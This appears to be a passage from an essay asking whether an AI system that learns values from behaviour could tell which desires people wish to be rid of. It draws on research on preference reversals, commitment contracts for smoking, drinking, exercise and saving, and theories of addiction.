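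The table also shows that hunger and the passing of time have separate effects. The people in the third row chose while hungry and received their snack just after lunch. If only hunger mattered, they should have switched towards fruit, but they switched heavily towards junk food. The people in the first and last rows were about as hungry on both occasions, so they could have predicted what they would want from their current appetite, but they switched too. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they would rather leave the self-control to their future selves.

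Read and van Leeuwen judged hunger by the time of day, so tiredness may account for some of the difference between the groups. Other states have similar effects, though. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment in which Loewenstein and colleagues offered people a choice between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. People who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who had already tried it and become curious. Drug craving is the state that matters most for unwanted desires, and it changes how much an addict will give for a dose.

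People who are hungry, or who want a nap before an exam, rarely wish to lose that desire permanently. An AI system that observed a person's appetite come and go could predict when she will want to eat, but it would need other evidence to conclude that she wishes she didn't.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

People's rankings can even reverse within a few minutes, with no change in their appetite or in the options. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They gave students pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, one offering a good chance of a small prize and the other a poor chance of a large one. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every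 time they had chosen the safer bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear under proper conditions, and tried to eliminate it in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). In one of their pairs, the safer bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The long shot gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. On average the first bet pays $3.86 and the second $3.85. Grether and Plott let some participants play for real money, in case the others hadn't thought carefully. They also asked some people what each bet was worth to them without mentioning a sale, in case the idea of selling had led people to name too high a price. The reversals persisted, and were if anything more common when the money was real.

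Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people answer the two questions by different methods. Someone who has to name a price starts from the amount she could win, since that is also in dollars, and then lowers it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. Someone who has to choose between the bets pays more attention to the chance of winning. If she already had a ranking of the bets, both questions should bring it out. Since they produce opposite rankings, she seems to work out at least one of them on the spot, from whatever the question makes prominent. Psychologists call such preferences constructed.

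Not every preference depends this much on how a question is put. The bets were unfamiliar and almost equally good, so the question could easily change their order, whereas people crave cigarettes without being asked anything. But an AI system that learns preferences by asking people to pick the better of two options could end up with the opposite ranking to one that asks them to put a value on each. The disagreement wouldn't be a sign of inner conflict, since a student who priced the long shot higher didn't want to stop liking it.

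### Which choice to trust

When someone's choice seems to have reversed only because time passed, there may be another explanation. She may have learned something, her circumstances may have changed, or she may have been unsure from the start. In the Chicago half of the grocery study, all the fruit and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were, so a shopper might have swapped a tomato for crisps because the tomato had gone soft. Sadoff and colleagues used mostly perishable foods of both kinds in Los Angeles, including bakery goods, and found the same pattern. They also argue that chance events, such as an unexpected visitor, should push people towards vegetables about as often as towards snacks, and so cannot explain a shift that mostly goes one way.

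That argument works for a group but is much weaker for an individual. Some of the Los Angeles shoppers had a second surprise chance to swap. Of those who had changed their first basket, 82% changed the second as well, but so did 57% of those who had left the first one alone. One swap is therefore weak evidence of what sort of person made it. Cerrone and colleagues mention a related difficulty. A record of what someone picked at each date usually fits several accounts of what she learned in between. Researchers can narrow these down by asking for amounts, such as how much pay she would want for the same work on each date, but a shopping history doesn't contain that information.

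Sometimes the earlier choice is the better guide. Imagine a shopper who orders carrots, oranges and salad, then swaps the oranges for crisps on her doorstep. The oranges are fine, and she has eaten both foods many times. In everything else she ordered and kept, she favoured fruit and vegetables over snacks, so she probably made the swap because the crisps were in front of her. Sadoff and colleagues used this reasoning to measure whether swapping left shoppers better or worse off. They estimated how much each shopper valued different kinds of food from the items that shoppers never swapped, then used those values to compare the basket she ordered with the one she ended up with. By this measure, swapping made about half of the inconsistent shoppers worse off.

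It did not make the other half worse off, so always trusting the first order would also lead to mistakes. Sadoff and colleagues estimate that making everyone keep their first order would harm about 15% of people if judged by their advance choices, and about 30% if judged by their choices on the day. The first figure is above zero because people also make mistakes when they plan. Even where the measure favours the earlier choice, it only identifies which basket better suits a shopper's settled tastes. It doesn't show that she wants to be rid of her liking for crisps.

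The later choice is the better guide when the earlier one was based on a bad forecast. Read and van Leeuwen describe research in which people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Someone who agrees to do it for a small payment, then refuses to continue after ten seconds, has reversed her preference because an immediate discomfort outweighs a later benefit, much as it does for the woman who skips the gym. But that woman knew what exercise was like when she made her plan, while the person with her hand in the water has only just found out what she agreed to. Plans for pleasant things can go wrong this way too. People who choose several snacks in advance ask for more variety than they want when the time comes, perhaps because they expect to tire of their favourite sooner than they do. If someone planned on five different chocolate bars but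 keeps asking for the same one, a learner should give her that one.

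## Commitment devices as evidence of what people want to stop

When a shopper orders oranges and then swaps them for crisps, an observer has to decide which choice better reflects what she wants. Some people make this clear before the temptation arrives by giving the crisps away, leaving the credit card at home, or betting a friend $500 that they will run a half marathon. Economists call these commitment devices. They look like the best behavioural evidence of an unwanted desire, because the person expects to want something later and gives something up now to stop herself from getting it.

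### Why anyone would pay for fewer choices

Most of the evidence comes from commitment contracts, which *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021) defines as contracts that restrict a person's choices or impose penalties with no financial upside. Someone whose preferences didn't change over time would have no reason to sign one, because she would gain nothing by committing to what she was going to do anyway and could lose money.

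The woman who plans to go to the gym and then stays at home has a reason to sign a commitment contract. Her β is 0.6, and a visit costs her $7 of effort and brings a later benefit of $10. A week ahead, the visit is worth 0.6 × (10 − 7) = 1.8 to her, but on the day it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 7 = −1, so she stays at home. Suppose she signs a contract that fines her $2, payable later, if she doesn't go. Going now also saves her the fine, so on the day the visit is worth 0.6 × (10 + 2) − 7 = 0.2, and she goes. If she foresees this, the contract gives her a visit she wants, and she never pays the fine.

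The contract becomes less attractive if there is, say, a 30% chance that she will be too ill to go. She should still sign, because the expected gain, 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26, is larger than the expected cost of the fine, 0.3 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.36. But a woman with a β of 0.3 would need a fine of about $14 to get herself to the gym. Her expected gain is 0.7 × 0.3 × (10 − 7) = 0.63, and her expected cost is 0.3 × 0.3 × 14 = 1.26. It therefore makes sense for her to refuse, even though her problem is worse and she is fully aware of it.

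Carrera and colleagues prove a similar, more general result. If people are even moderately uncertain about how hard it will be to keep a commitment, the standard model predicts that hardly anyone will want one, and that people who think they have worse self-control problems will want one less. So a person who turns down a commitment contract may still hate the habit. The result also makes it puzzling that so many people in experiments accept these contracts.

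### Paying to stay sober

The strongest case for taking these contracts at face value comes from Chennai, India. In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers who typically drank the equivalent of three to nine standard drinks a day, nearly all of it rum or brandy. For three weeks the men came to a study office every evening except Sunday, took a breathalyser test, and answered questions about their work, spending and drinking. One group received 90 rupees a visit regardless of the test result. Another received 60 rupees if they had been drinking and 120 if they were sober, a difference of about a fifth of their daily earnings of roughly 300 rupees.

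The third group tried the sobriety pay for three days. Then, for each of the next two weeks, they chose between it and a flat payment. A man who preferred it to a flat 90 rupees might simply have expected to make money by being sober most evenings. About half the group preferred it to a flat 120 rupees, which is more telling because they could only break even or lose money. About a third preferred it even to a flat 150 rupees, which was certain to cost them 30 rupees on an evening when they were sober and 90 when they weren't. They gave up between 10 and 30% of a day's earnings each time.

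The Chennai result is unusual. In the earlier studies Schilbach collected, charging for a commitment, even a tiny amount, usually deterred most of the people who would accept it for free. In the experiment in which Berkeley participants transcribed blurry Greek letters, 59% accepted a commitment when it was free and 9% when it cost 25 cents. In a study of students who played computer games, 79% took a free commitment device, but only 10% would pay anything for it. There are other exceptions. In a group of Kenyan dairy farmers, 86% accepted a 15% lower price for their milk in order to be paid less often.

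Schilbach suggests several reasons why the drivers were willing to pay. The average man had been drinking for more than a decade, long enough to learn what alcohol did to him. Many told the surveyors they badly wanted to drink less. They had also already tried the sobriety pay, and the money they gave up came from the study rather than their own earnings, which probably made it easier to part with.

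The men may also have wanted to please the surveyors. Schilbach points out that they chose three times over two weeks, so they had time to learn that the only consequence of turning up drunk was that they might earn less. Demand for the sobriety pay rose slightly over that time rather than falling. His reply is fair, but it doesn't rule out politeness. A good test would have been to offer the men a contract that paid them to drink and see how many accepted.

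The incentive pay mostly led men to put off drinking until later in the evening. Men in the two groups that received it or could choose it were about 13 percentage points more likely to arrive sober than men on flat pay, and they had about one drink fewer before the visit, from a base of nearly three. Their total drinking fell by only about 0.3 drinks a day, which Schilbach could not distinguish from no change. They also saved about 50% more money at the study office, although they did not earn noticeably more.

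The men therefore paid to be sober until they had visited the office. Some may have wanted to drink less overall and failed. Others may have wanted a clear head while pedalling, or to keep the day's takings until they got home, and may have looked forward to the rum even more. From these choices, a learner could reasonably infer that the men wanted help with not drinking during the day, but it would be guessing if it inferred that they wanted to stop wanting alcohol.

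Men who were sober when they chose were also much more likely to pick the sobriety pay. Drink may have affected the decision, or the pay may have worked better for men who could already arrive sober. If drink affected the decision, the same man might ask for the restriction before drinking and decline it after, and a system that offered to restrict him would have to decide which answer to accept.

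### A deposit against smoking

A contract that lasts six months and covers every cigarette comes closer to showing a wish to be free of a habit. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) had a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offer such a contract to 781 smokers. Those who signed put money into an account that paid no interest, and a bank employee usually visited every week to collect deposits. After six months they took a urine test for nicotine, and if they failed, the bank gave the whole balance to charity.

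About 73% of the smokers said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, and 18% said they wanted to stop now. Only 83 of the 781 (11%) signed the commitment contract. By the end, they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in the same six months. Two thirds of those who signed failed the test.

The contract nevertheless helped some people quit. A year after the offer, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone it could find. It had already returned or given away all the deposits, so nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who hadn't, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test. This is a large effect, since only 9 to 15% of the comparison group passed.

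Giné and colleagues noticed that the 89% of smokers who refused the contract went on to quit at about the same rate as smokers who had never been offered one. If the 11% who accepted had been the smokers who most wanted to quit, those who refused should have quit at a lower rate. The figures therefore don't support the view that only the 11% really wanted to quit and the rest were just saying so. Smokers may differ less in how much they want to stop than in how much they think a contract would help.

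The smokers who signed differed from those who refused mainly in expecting to quit. Before the offer, 74% of signers had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who refused. This expectation still predicted signing after the researchers adjusted for other differences, but wanting to quit did not reliably predict it. Signers were no more likely than the others to say they were so addicted that they needed help (48% against 50%). Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who has tried everything and failed every time, would expect to lose his deposit, so he probably would not sign. An AI system that relied on contracts to infer who wants to quit would therefore group him with smokers who are content to smoke.

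### Contracts to go more and contracts to go less

Carrera and colleagues made the most damaging discovery about these contracts by offering people the opposite of what they were supposed to want. They studied 1,248 members of a university gym in the American Midwest, many of them students or staff. One question offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the person went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Other questions set the target at 8 or 16 visits. Nobody could gain money by choosing the conditional payment, but 64% chose it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

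On their own, these figures would look like proof that people wanted to make themselves exercise. The contracts also worked. The researchers gave the 12-visit contract to some people at random, and it raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had said they wanted it. (It raised attendance by 4 visits among those who had said they didn't.)

But participants could also choose to receive the $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34% did. Nearly half of the people who signed up to go at least 12 times also signed up to go fewer than 12, and people who accepted one kind of contract were more likely than others to accept the opposite kind. Someone might reasonably want to commit to exercising more, or conceivably less, but they can't be using both contracts to control themselves.

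The researchers were surprised to see this pattern in their first group of participants, so they repeated the questions with a second group, who answered the same way. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it. Only 3.5% of participants failed a question meant to catch people who weren't reading, and leaving out everyone who failed a check of this kind lowered demand for the "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%. People also hadn't misread "fewer" as "more", since those who expected to go often thought they were less likely to succeed under a "fewer" contract. People who expected to go well above the limit were nearly as likely as everyone else to accept a "fewer" contract, so most were not just agreeing to something they would have done anyway.

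The better explanation is noise. It takes some effort to work out what a conditional payment is worth, and people get it wrong in both directions. Some may also like saying yes to offers, or assume that a researcher wouldn't offer them something useless. When the choice is only yes or no, random mistakes don't cancel out. Carrera and colleagues give an example in which 5% of people want an option and 10% of choices are mistakes. Of the people who want it, 90% choose it (4.5% of the total), and 10% of everyone else chooses it by mistake (another 9.5%). So 14% choose it, nearly three times as many as want it, and only about a third of those who chose it wanted it.

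Noise also explains why the same people took both contracts. If most careful people would find both unattractive, accepting either usually takes a large mistake, and people prone to large mistakes will make them about both.

Asking twice helps a learner less than it seems to, because the same people tend to repeat their mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, about 80% of the people in the example who said yes twice would really want the option, but the actual share is lower. Excluding everyone who also accepted the opposite contract doesn't solve the problem either, because Carrera and colleagues found that people who took only the "more" contract valued changing their behaviour no more than the rest did.

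### Awareness, and what it did to demand

Before asking any of these questions, the researchers showed half the participants a graph of their visits over the past 20 weeks, which had no effect. For later groups, they also asked people to estimate their weekly average from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their visits by about one a week. These people lowered their forecasts, and fewer of them took the contracts to go more. If people signed because they knew their own weakness, teaching them about it should have made more of them sign.

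The warning was true. Without payment, participants expected to go 11.5 times in the four weeks and went 7.2 times. Carrera and colleagues used the gaps between what people planned, predicted and did to estimate an average β of 0.55, near the middle of the range in the few studies that estimate both actual and expected β. Participants expected a β of 0.84 on average, so they foresaw only about a third of their present bias. The warning lowered the expected β from 0.86 to 0.78, and people less confident of reaching 12 visits have more reason to take the certain $80.

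So the typical signer did not understand her own weakness especially well. People who were more overconfident about their attendance were more likely to sign, and the estimated β of those who signed was only slightly lower than that of those who didn't. Of the people who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it, 35% missed the target and lost the $80. Carrera and colleagues estimate that, even counting the benefits of the extra exercise, signing up left the average person worse off by $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16.

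These estimates measure people's welfare by their long-run plans. Some economists dispute that standard, and anyone who gives equal weight to a person's choice on the day would calculate welfare differently. But the contracts did badly even by this standard, which is the one most favourable to commitment.

### Putting a price on changing oneself

Carrera and colleagues propose a better measure, the behaviour change premium, which is based on how much someone would pay for an incentive. Suppose a gym offers a woman an extra $1 for each visit, and she expects to go 8 times. If she is happy with how often she goes, the offer should be worth about $8 to her. It might lead her to make one or two more visits, but she was undecided about those, so they add almost nothing to its value. If she says the offer is worth $11, the extra $3 is the premium, the amount she would pay to get herself to the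 gym more often.

In the model, the size of the premium depends on how much of a problem she thinks she has. Write b for the later benefit of a visit, p for what the gym already pays her per visit, and β̃ for the β she expects of herself. For a small increase in the payment,

premium ≈ (1 − β̃) × (b + p) × extra visits she expects to make

If she expects no present focus, β̃ is 1 and the premium is zero. It is also zero if she expects the money to make no difference to how often she goes. The premium is large only if she thinks she would otherwise skip visits she wants to make, and that the money would get her to go.

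The gym members predicted how often they would go, and said what an incentive would be worth to them, at six rates from $1 to $12 a visit. They expected about 11.5 visits with no payment and 12.9 with a payment of $1, so the first dollar should have been worth a little over $12 to people with no wish to change. The members valued it at $18.30 on average, a premium of about $6. For later increases, the premium averaged $1.20 for each extra dollar per visit. Carrera and colleagues rely on the lower figure, since some people may have put a high value on the first dollar just because they liked being offered an incentive. Participants expected each extra dollar to add about two thirds of a visit, so $1.20 works out at $1.78 per additional visit.

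The premium varied as a measure of self-knowledge should. It was higher among people whose goal exceeded their forecast and among those who were less overconfident, and close to zero for people who didn't expect the incentive to change what they did. The warning about overestimation raised the premium from $0.66 to about $2 but reduced demand for the contracts. A learner that only counted signed contracts would have concluded that these people now cared less about exercising more, when they were willing to pay more for it.

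Mistakes matter less with this method because people who name too high a price offset people who name too low a price, which can't happen when they can only answer yes or no. But the errors cancel only in the average of a large group. A third of the individual estimates were negative, as though the person would pay to go to the gym less, and a person's premium at one rate was only weakly related to their premium at another. The method can show that a gym's members would, on the whole, like to go more often, but a system that serves one person at a time needs to know which members would, and the method can't reliably identify them.

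### Penalties that were too small

People who sign a contract because they want to change can also choose the wrong one. For *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) worked with a Philippine bank that offered low-income customers a savings account with fixed instalments. Customers chose their own goal, schedule and penalty for falling behind. Of those offered the account, 27% opened one. The offer raised bank savings by an average of 429 pesos, while people without the offer saved 27 pesos. But 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and paid a penalty of roughly a day's wage, and more than half of the defaulters made no payment after the first.

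Nearly everyone either stopped at once or completed the whole plan. If bad luck had caused the defaults, they would have been scattered over the months. John thinks many customers had set their penalties too low, and the example of the gym-goer shows how that happens. Her β is 0.6, but suppose she expects it to be 0.65. She calculates that a $1 fine will be enough to make her go, because 0.65 × (10 + 1) − 7 = 0.15. On the day, the visit is worth 0.6 × (10 + 1) − 7 = −0.4, so she stays at home and pays the dollar. If she had overestimated her β by slightly more, she would have seen no need for a contract and would not have lost the dollar.

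John measured how inconsistent people's choices were over time and how much temptation they said they felt. Among equally inconsistent people, those who recognised the problem were less likely to open an account. Those who did open one set higher penalties and defaulted less often. So a list of the bank's customers would include too many people who had misjudged themselves and leave out many who understood their weakness well enough to stay away.

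Giné and colleagues also mention a complication with savings accounts: someone may lock her money away to protect it from a spouse or from relatives who ask for loans. She is then restricting her own choices to frustrate other people's desires rather than her own.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, which summarizes John's study and others like it, reports that more than half of the people who commit to something often fail to follow through. A default is therefore weak evidence about whether the person meant the commitment. Some of the smokers who lost their deposits told interviewers that they had cut down, and a failed attempt may make a later one more likely to succeed.

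### When people choose again and again

Innovations for Poverty Action found one clear exception to the pattern of failure, a 13-month experiment with data-entry workers in India. There were 102 workers, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports that on randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. They earned their normal rate for each field they typed if they reached it, and half that rate if they missed it. A worker who set no target risked nothing, but workers still set one 36% of the time, and then missed it on fewer than 3% of days.

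Kaur and colleagues had an independent sign of which workers needed such a contract. The firm paid all workers weekly, but different workers had different paydays. Output was about 8% higher on paydays than at the start of the pay week. Some workers sped up far more than others as payday approached, which suggests that these workers found it harder to work for money that was still days away. If people set targets to control themselves, these workers should have set them most often.

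At first they didn't. Both groups tried out the targets about equally often, much as the noise explanation would predict. Over the following months, workers with small payday effects gradually gave the targets up, while many workers with large payday effects who had initially set none began to set them. After two months, the workers who sped up most for payday were 73% more likely than the others to set a target. Their payday effects hadn't changed, so they seem to have learned how the targets affected them.

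This is the best available answer to the finding about gym contracts. A first choice may reflect little more than curiosity or politeness, but a choice that someone keeps making after experiencing its drawbacks is much better evidence. Schilbach's drivers had some of this experience, and the gym members had none. But the typing office was a favourable setting for learning, because workers could choose again every few days and found out by evening whether they had chosen well. Someone who signs a six-month contract to stop smoking has to wait six months to find out.

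The workers also responded to uncertainty as the theory predicts. Some computers slowed down badly whenever the network was busy. Workers assigned to a reliable machine were more likely to set a target if asked the evening before than if asked the same morning, when the temptation to slack was closer. This difference disappeared for workers on unreliable machines, because in the evening nobody knew how the network would behave. An AI system that ignored the network would have wrongly inferred that these workers cared less about working hard.

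### Limits people set for themselves

People also restrict themselves outside experiments. Gamblers can ask a casino or betting site to bar them, and people who scroll too long at night can set a daily limit on their phones. No researcher has offered them a contract, so politeness and the habit of saying yes explain less of what they do. They may still be under pressure from other people, as when a gambler's wife says she will leave unless he bars himself.

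A phone limit takes almost no effort to set and, if the owner can override it, little to break. Setting one is therefore weak evidence that she wants to use her phone less, as accepting a free contract would be. If she overrides the limit one night, she may have given in, or she may have decided it was a silly idea. What she does the next morning helps show which. If she restores the limit each time, for weeks, she is much like the experienced typists, who knew what their targets would cost them and set them again. If she never restores it, a system that kept reminding her of it would be holding her to a plan she had dropped.

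Even the most persuasive of these commitments depend only on what someone does. The drivers received more if they arrived sober, the smokers got their money back if a urine test found no nicotine, and the typists earned their full rate if they typed enough. A smoker could pass the test while craving cigarettes as strongly as on the day she signed. She has shown what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, since she has taken steps to make her desire to abstain prevail, but she hasn't shown that she would rather not have the craving. The smoker who is fond of her cigarettes but is saving for a trip could sign the same contract if she doubted that she would otherwise abstain until spring.

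One question on the Mindanao survey was more directly about the desire to smoke. Giné and colleagues asked smokers whether they tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke. More than half said they did, including 66% of those who later signed the contract and 51% of those who refused it. These smokers were trying to prevent the craving itself, and many of them did so without wanting a contract.

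Most of them probably avoided the craving in order to avoid the cigarette, so this too may be evidence about the act of smoking rather than the craving. Cases in which the person can't smoke anyway would distinguish the two. For example, a smoker on a ten-hour flight might turn off a film because its characters keep lighting up. She can't smoke until she lands, so all she gains by missing the end is a few hours of not wanting a cigarette.

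## Addiction as wanting without liking

Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, use this finding to show how much craving depends on signs that the drug is within reach. They theorize that addictive drugs can change the brain so that a person wants a drug more and more without enjoying it more. If they are right, there is a reason to give some cravings less weight, whatever the person says about them.

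Frankfurt invented the unwilling addict, who hates his addiction, to make a point about the will. Researchers disagree about how many real drug users resemble him.

### How wanting grows

People become addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. They also relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. These facts are hard to explain if people start taking a drug because it feels good and continue because stopping feels terrible, which was the usual account of addiction for much of the twentieth century.

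Robinson and Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed their alternative in 1993. It grew partly out of experiments on what rats enjoy. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Most researchers then believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure, so a rat without dopamine should have stopped licking its lips. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But the rats licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. They still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, without any sign that they liked it more.

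The theory combines this with the discovery that addictive drugs can cause sensitisation, the reverse of tolerance. When a vulnerable person or animal takes such a drug repeatedly, with breaks in between, the dopamine system starts to react more strongly to it. This effect can last for years after the last dose, though tolerance may hide it for the first few weeks. That may help explain why craving can be stronger a month after quitting than in the first few days.

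Suppose a man usually takes cocaine in a friend's kitchen. Each dose releases dopamine, and his brain learns to associate the kitchen, the friend and the mirror on the table with the drug. These cues then begin to trigger dopamine and a pull towards the drug. As his dopamine system becomes sensitised, the same cues trigger a stronger pull. His enjoyment depends on different brain circuits, so it can stay the same or decline. The pull comes in bursts when he encounters a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, and stress makes the bursts stronger. Robinson and Berridge put this "wanting" in quotation marks because it can occur without conscious desire.

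Striking evidence that wanting can separate from liking comes from rats that sought out painful shocks. Rats normally avoid an electrified rod after touching it once or twice. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region that can activate the wanting system, whenever certain rats came near the rod. These rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though the shocks seem to have remained unpleasant. When researchers paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, the rats pursued the paired reward and ignored the other.

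Experiments on people bear more directly on what a value learner would observe. In one, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both were worthless and often insisted they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar experiment, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine they thought was a placebo, but not for a real one.

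Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which in some cases lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or sex. Other patients crave their dopamine-boosting medication and take far more of it than their doctors prescribe, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it "remained high and stable", so someone's desire for alcohol can grow out of proportion to their enjoyment even when they enjoy it as much as ever.

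Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, but they don't claim it covers everyone who takes drugs. They note that only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many users never become sensitised. The evidence is also weaker for some drugs than for others, and they admit that the human evidence on opioids is scant and somewhat contradictory. Critics point to brain scans of people addicted to heroin in which a dose produced euphoria but no measurable release of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that such scans are insensitive, since a fivefold rise in dopamine may change the reading by only about 10%. The people in the scans had also taken methadone a day earlier, so tolerance could have hidden any sensitisation.

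### A reason to discount a desire without asking

An AI system that infers people's values from their choices treats effort as a sign of how much they value something. If a woman walks two miles in the rain for a particular loaf of bread, she probably expects to enjoy it or has some other reason to want it. The inference works because people usually want what they have enjoyed or believe is worth having.

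Sensitisation weakens desire's connections to both judgement and past pleasure. The philosophers Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, contrast a craving with the desire for a new gadget. Someone who reads that the gadget is clumsy and badly made loses the desire without having to resist it. But an addict can know that another dose would destroy everything she cares about and still feel a rush of desire when she sees the drug. Dill and Holton point out that ordinary appetites, such as a craving for chocolate, can also persist against a person's better judgement. However, the strength of an ordinary appetite still roughly matches the pleasure the food has given, whereas an addictive drug raises dopamine directly and produces a desire far stronger than its pleasures would justify.

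In a sensitised user, then, part of the craving's strength doesn't reflect what the drug is worth to her. A learner that accounted for this could discount that part without asking her anything. It shouldn't discount the whole desire, since the drinkers in the ten-year study still liked alcohol. It also shouldn't discount every desire that exceeds the pleasure it brings. A man may train miserably for months because he cares about finishing a marathon. The learner would need evidence that a drug had produced the excess, which would be hard to get outside a laboratory.

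Like the argument about unwanted desires, this one concludes that the craving should count for less, but it starts from how the person's desire came about rather than from what she wishes. The difference matters for Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted to have his craving. The theory would still give a learner as much reason to discount it as to discount the unwilling addict's. The difference also matters for the cocaine users who pressed the button without knowing why, because they could hardly have wished to be rid of a desire they didn't know they had.

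### Addiction as a choice

Several rival theories hold that people who take drugs choose to take them. They disagree about how well people choose, and so about whether users would want to be rid of the desire.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy made the boldest case for good choices in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, a person's past consumption builds up a stock, S, and her satisfaction today, u(c, S), depends on both that stock and how much she consumes now, c. For a harmful addiction, two conditions hold:

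∂u/∂S < 0 and ∂²u/∂c∂S > 0

The first condition means that the more she has smoked, the worse off she is today. The second means that the more she has smoked, the more she gains from another cigarette. She foresees both effects and chooses the plan that is best over her whole life, discounting the future exponentially, with no present focus. Becker and Murphy allow that addicts can be unhappy. Someone who starts drinking heavily after a divorce may be miserable, but on their account she would be more miserable if somebody stopped her.

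This smoker would have no use for a commitment contract, but she might still wish she weren't addicted. Her stock of past smoking makes her worse off, so she would gladly take a pill that wiped it out. That pill would undo the harm of past smoking as well as the craving, so it isn't quite the same as one that removes only the craving. But even in the model most favorable to users' choices, a person can choose to smoke every day and be sorry that smoking is now her best option.

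Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi added present focus to this model in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001). They found that American smokers cut down after their state passed a tax rise but before it took effect. Smokers evidently look ahead, as Becker and Murphy had predicted, but present-focused smokers do too, so the finding fits both models. But Gruber and Kőszegi estimated that the best tax on a packet of cigarettes would be at least a dollar higher if smokers are present-focused, because the tax would help them smoke less, as they had hoped to. A learner could therefore predict smokers' purchases very well and still not know whether a higher price would help or harm them.

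A present-focused smoker wants to smoke today and abstain tomorrow. She has reason to object to tomorrow's craving, because it will spoil her plan, but in the model she has no reason to object to today's. Tomorrow, she will feel the same way about that day's cigarette and the next day's craving.

Heyman views addiction as disordered choice, in which users compare the drug with the best alternative at that moment and neglect how each choice affects later ones. Suppose that for someone who hasn't used for a long time, a day with the drug is worth 9 and a day without it 7. Using every day damages her health, work and friendships, until a day with the drug is worth 3 and a day without it 1. The drug is better by 2 every day, so if she decides one day at a time, she will always use it and end up with 3 a day, when she could have had 7 by not using. Whether she wants to be rid of the desire may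 depend on whether she is thinking about this evening or the coming year.

### What drugs do for people

The philosopher Hanna Pickard asks why people keep using drugs when the harm is obvious and severe. In an interview, Biomedical Odyssey's *Responsibility Without Blame* (2019), she says that drugs have great value to people, especially those who are suffering and have no realistic hope of a better life or of lasting relief by other means. She thinks it is no coincidence that addiction is associated with poverty, unemployment, mental disorders and a history of abuse.

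Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, adds that being an addict can be a source of value. A user's days may revolve around getting the drug, and most of her friends may use it too, so she might not know who she was if she stopped.

Pickard's evidence for the power of such identities begins with an informal study by the psychologist Robert West. He asked long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers, and half said they were ex-smokers. Six months later, half of those were still not smoking, while everyone who had answered "smoker" was smoking again. Pickard notes that the first group may have had some inkling that they would succeed, but larger studies have also linked a non-addict identity to lasting abstinence. She suggests that if valuing an ex-addict identity helps people abstain, valuing an addict identity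 may help keep others using. That's a reasonable guess, but West's smokers had all just tried to stop, so his study can't show what keeps people from trying.

On Pickard's view, many drug users wouldn't simply want the desire gone. If a woman uses heroin to dull her grief, a pill that removed her desire for heroin would leave the grief and take away her motive for doing the one thing that helps. She would probably much rather be rid of the grief. An AI system that treated her craving as a fault to correct would overlook why she uses heroin.

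Pickard's view and incentive sensitisation may both be true, because there may be more than one kind of craving. In a paper arguing that craving is not irresistible, Pickard distinguishes cravings set off by cues, cravings for something the drug helps a person achieve, and cravings that come from attachment to the drug. Robinson and Berridge's theory mainly concerns the first kind. The grieving woman craves the drug for what it helps her achieve, so her craving gives a learner useful information about what is missing from her life. The sight of a needle might also set off cravings in her, and the two kinds could feel much alike.

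A user who says she is content may also not understand what the drug is doing to her. Pickard argues in *Denial in Addiction* that denial is central to addiction. Endorsement on reflection has to be informed, so contentment that depends on denial wouldn't count as endorsement.

### Rejecting the drug or changing one's mind

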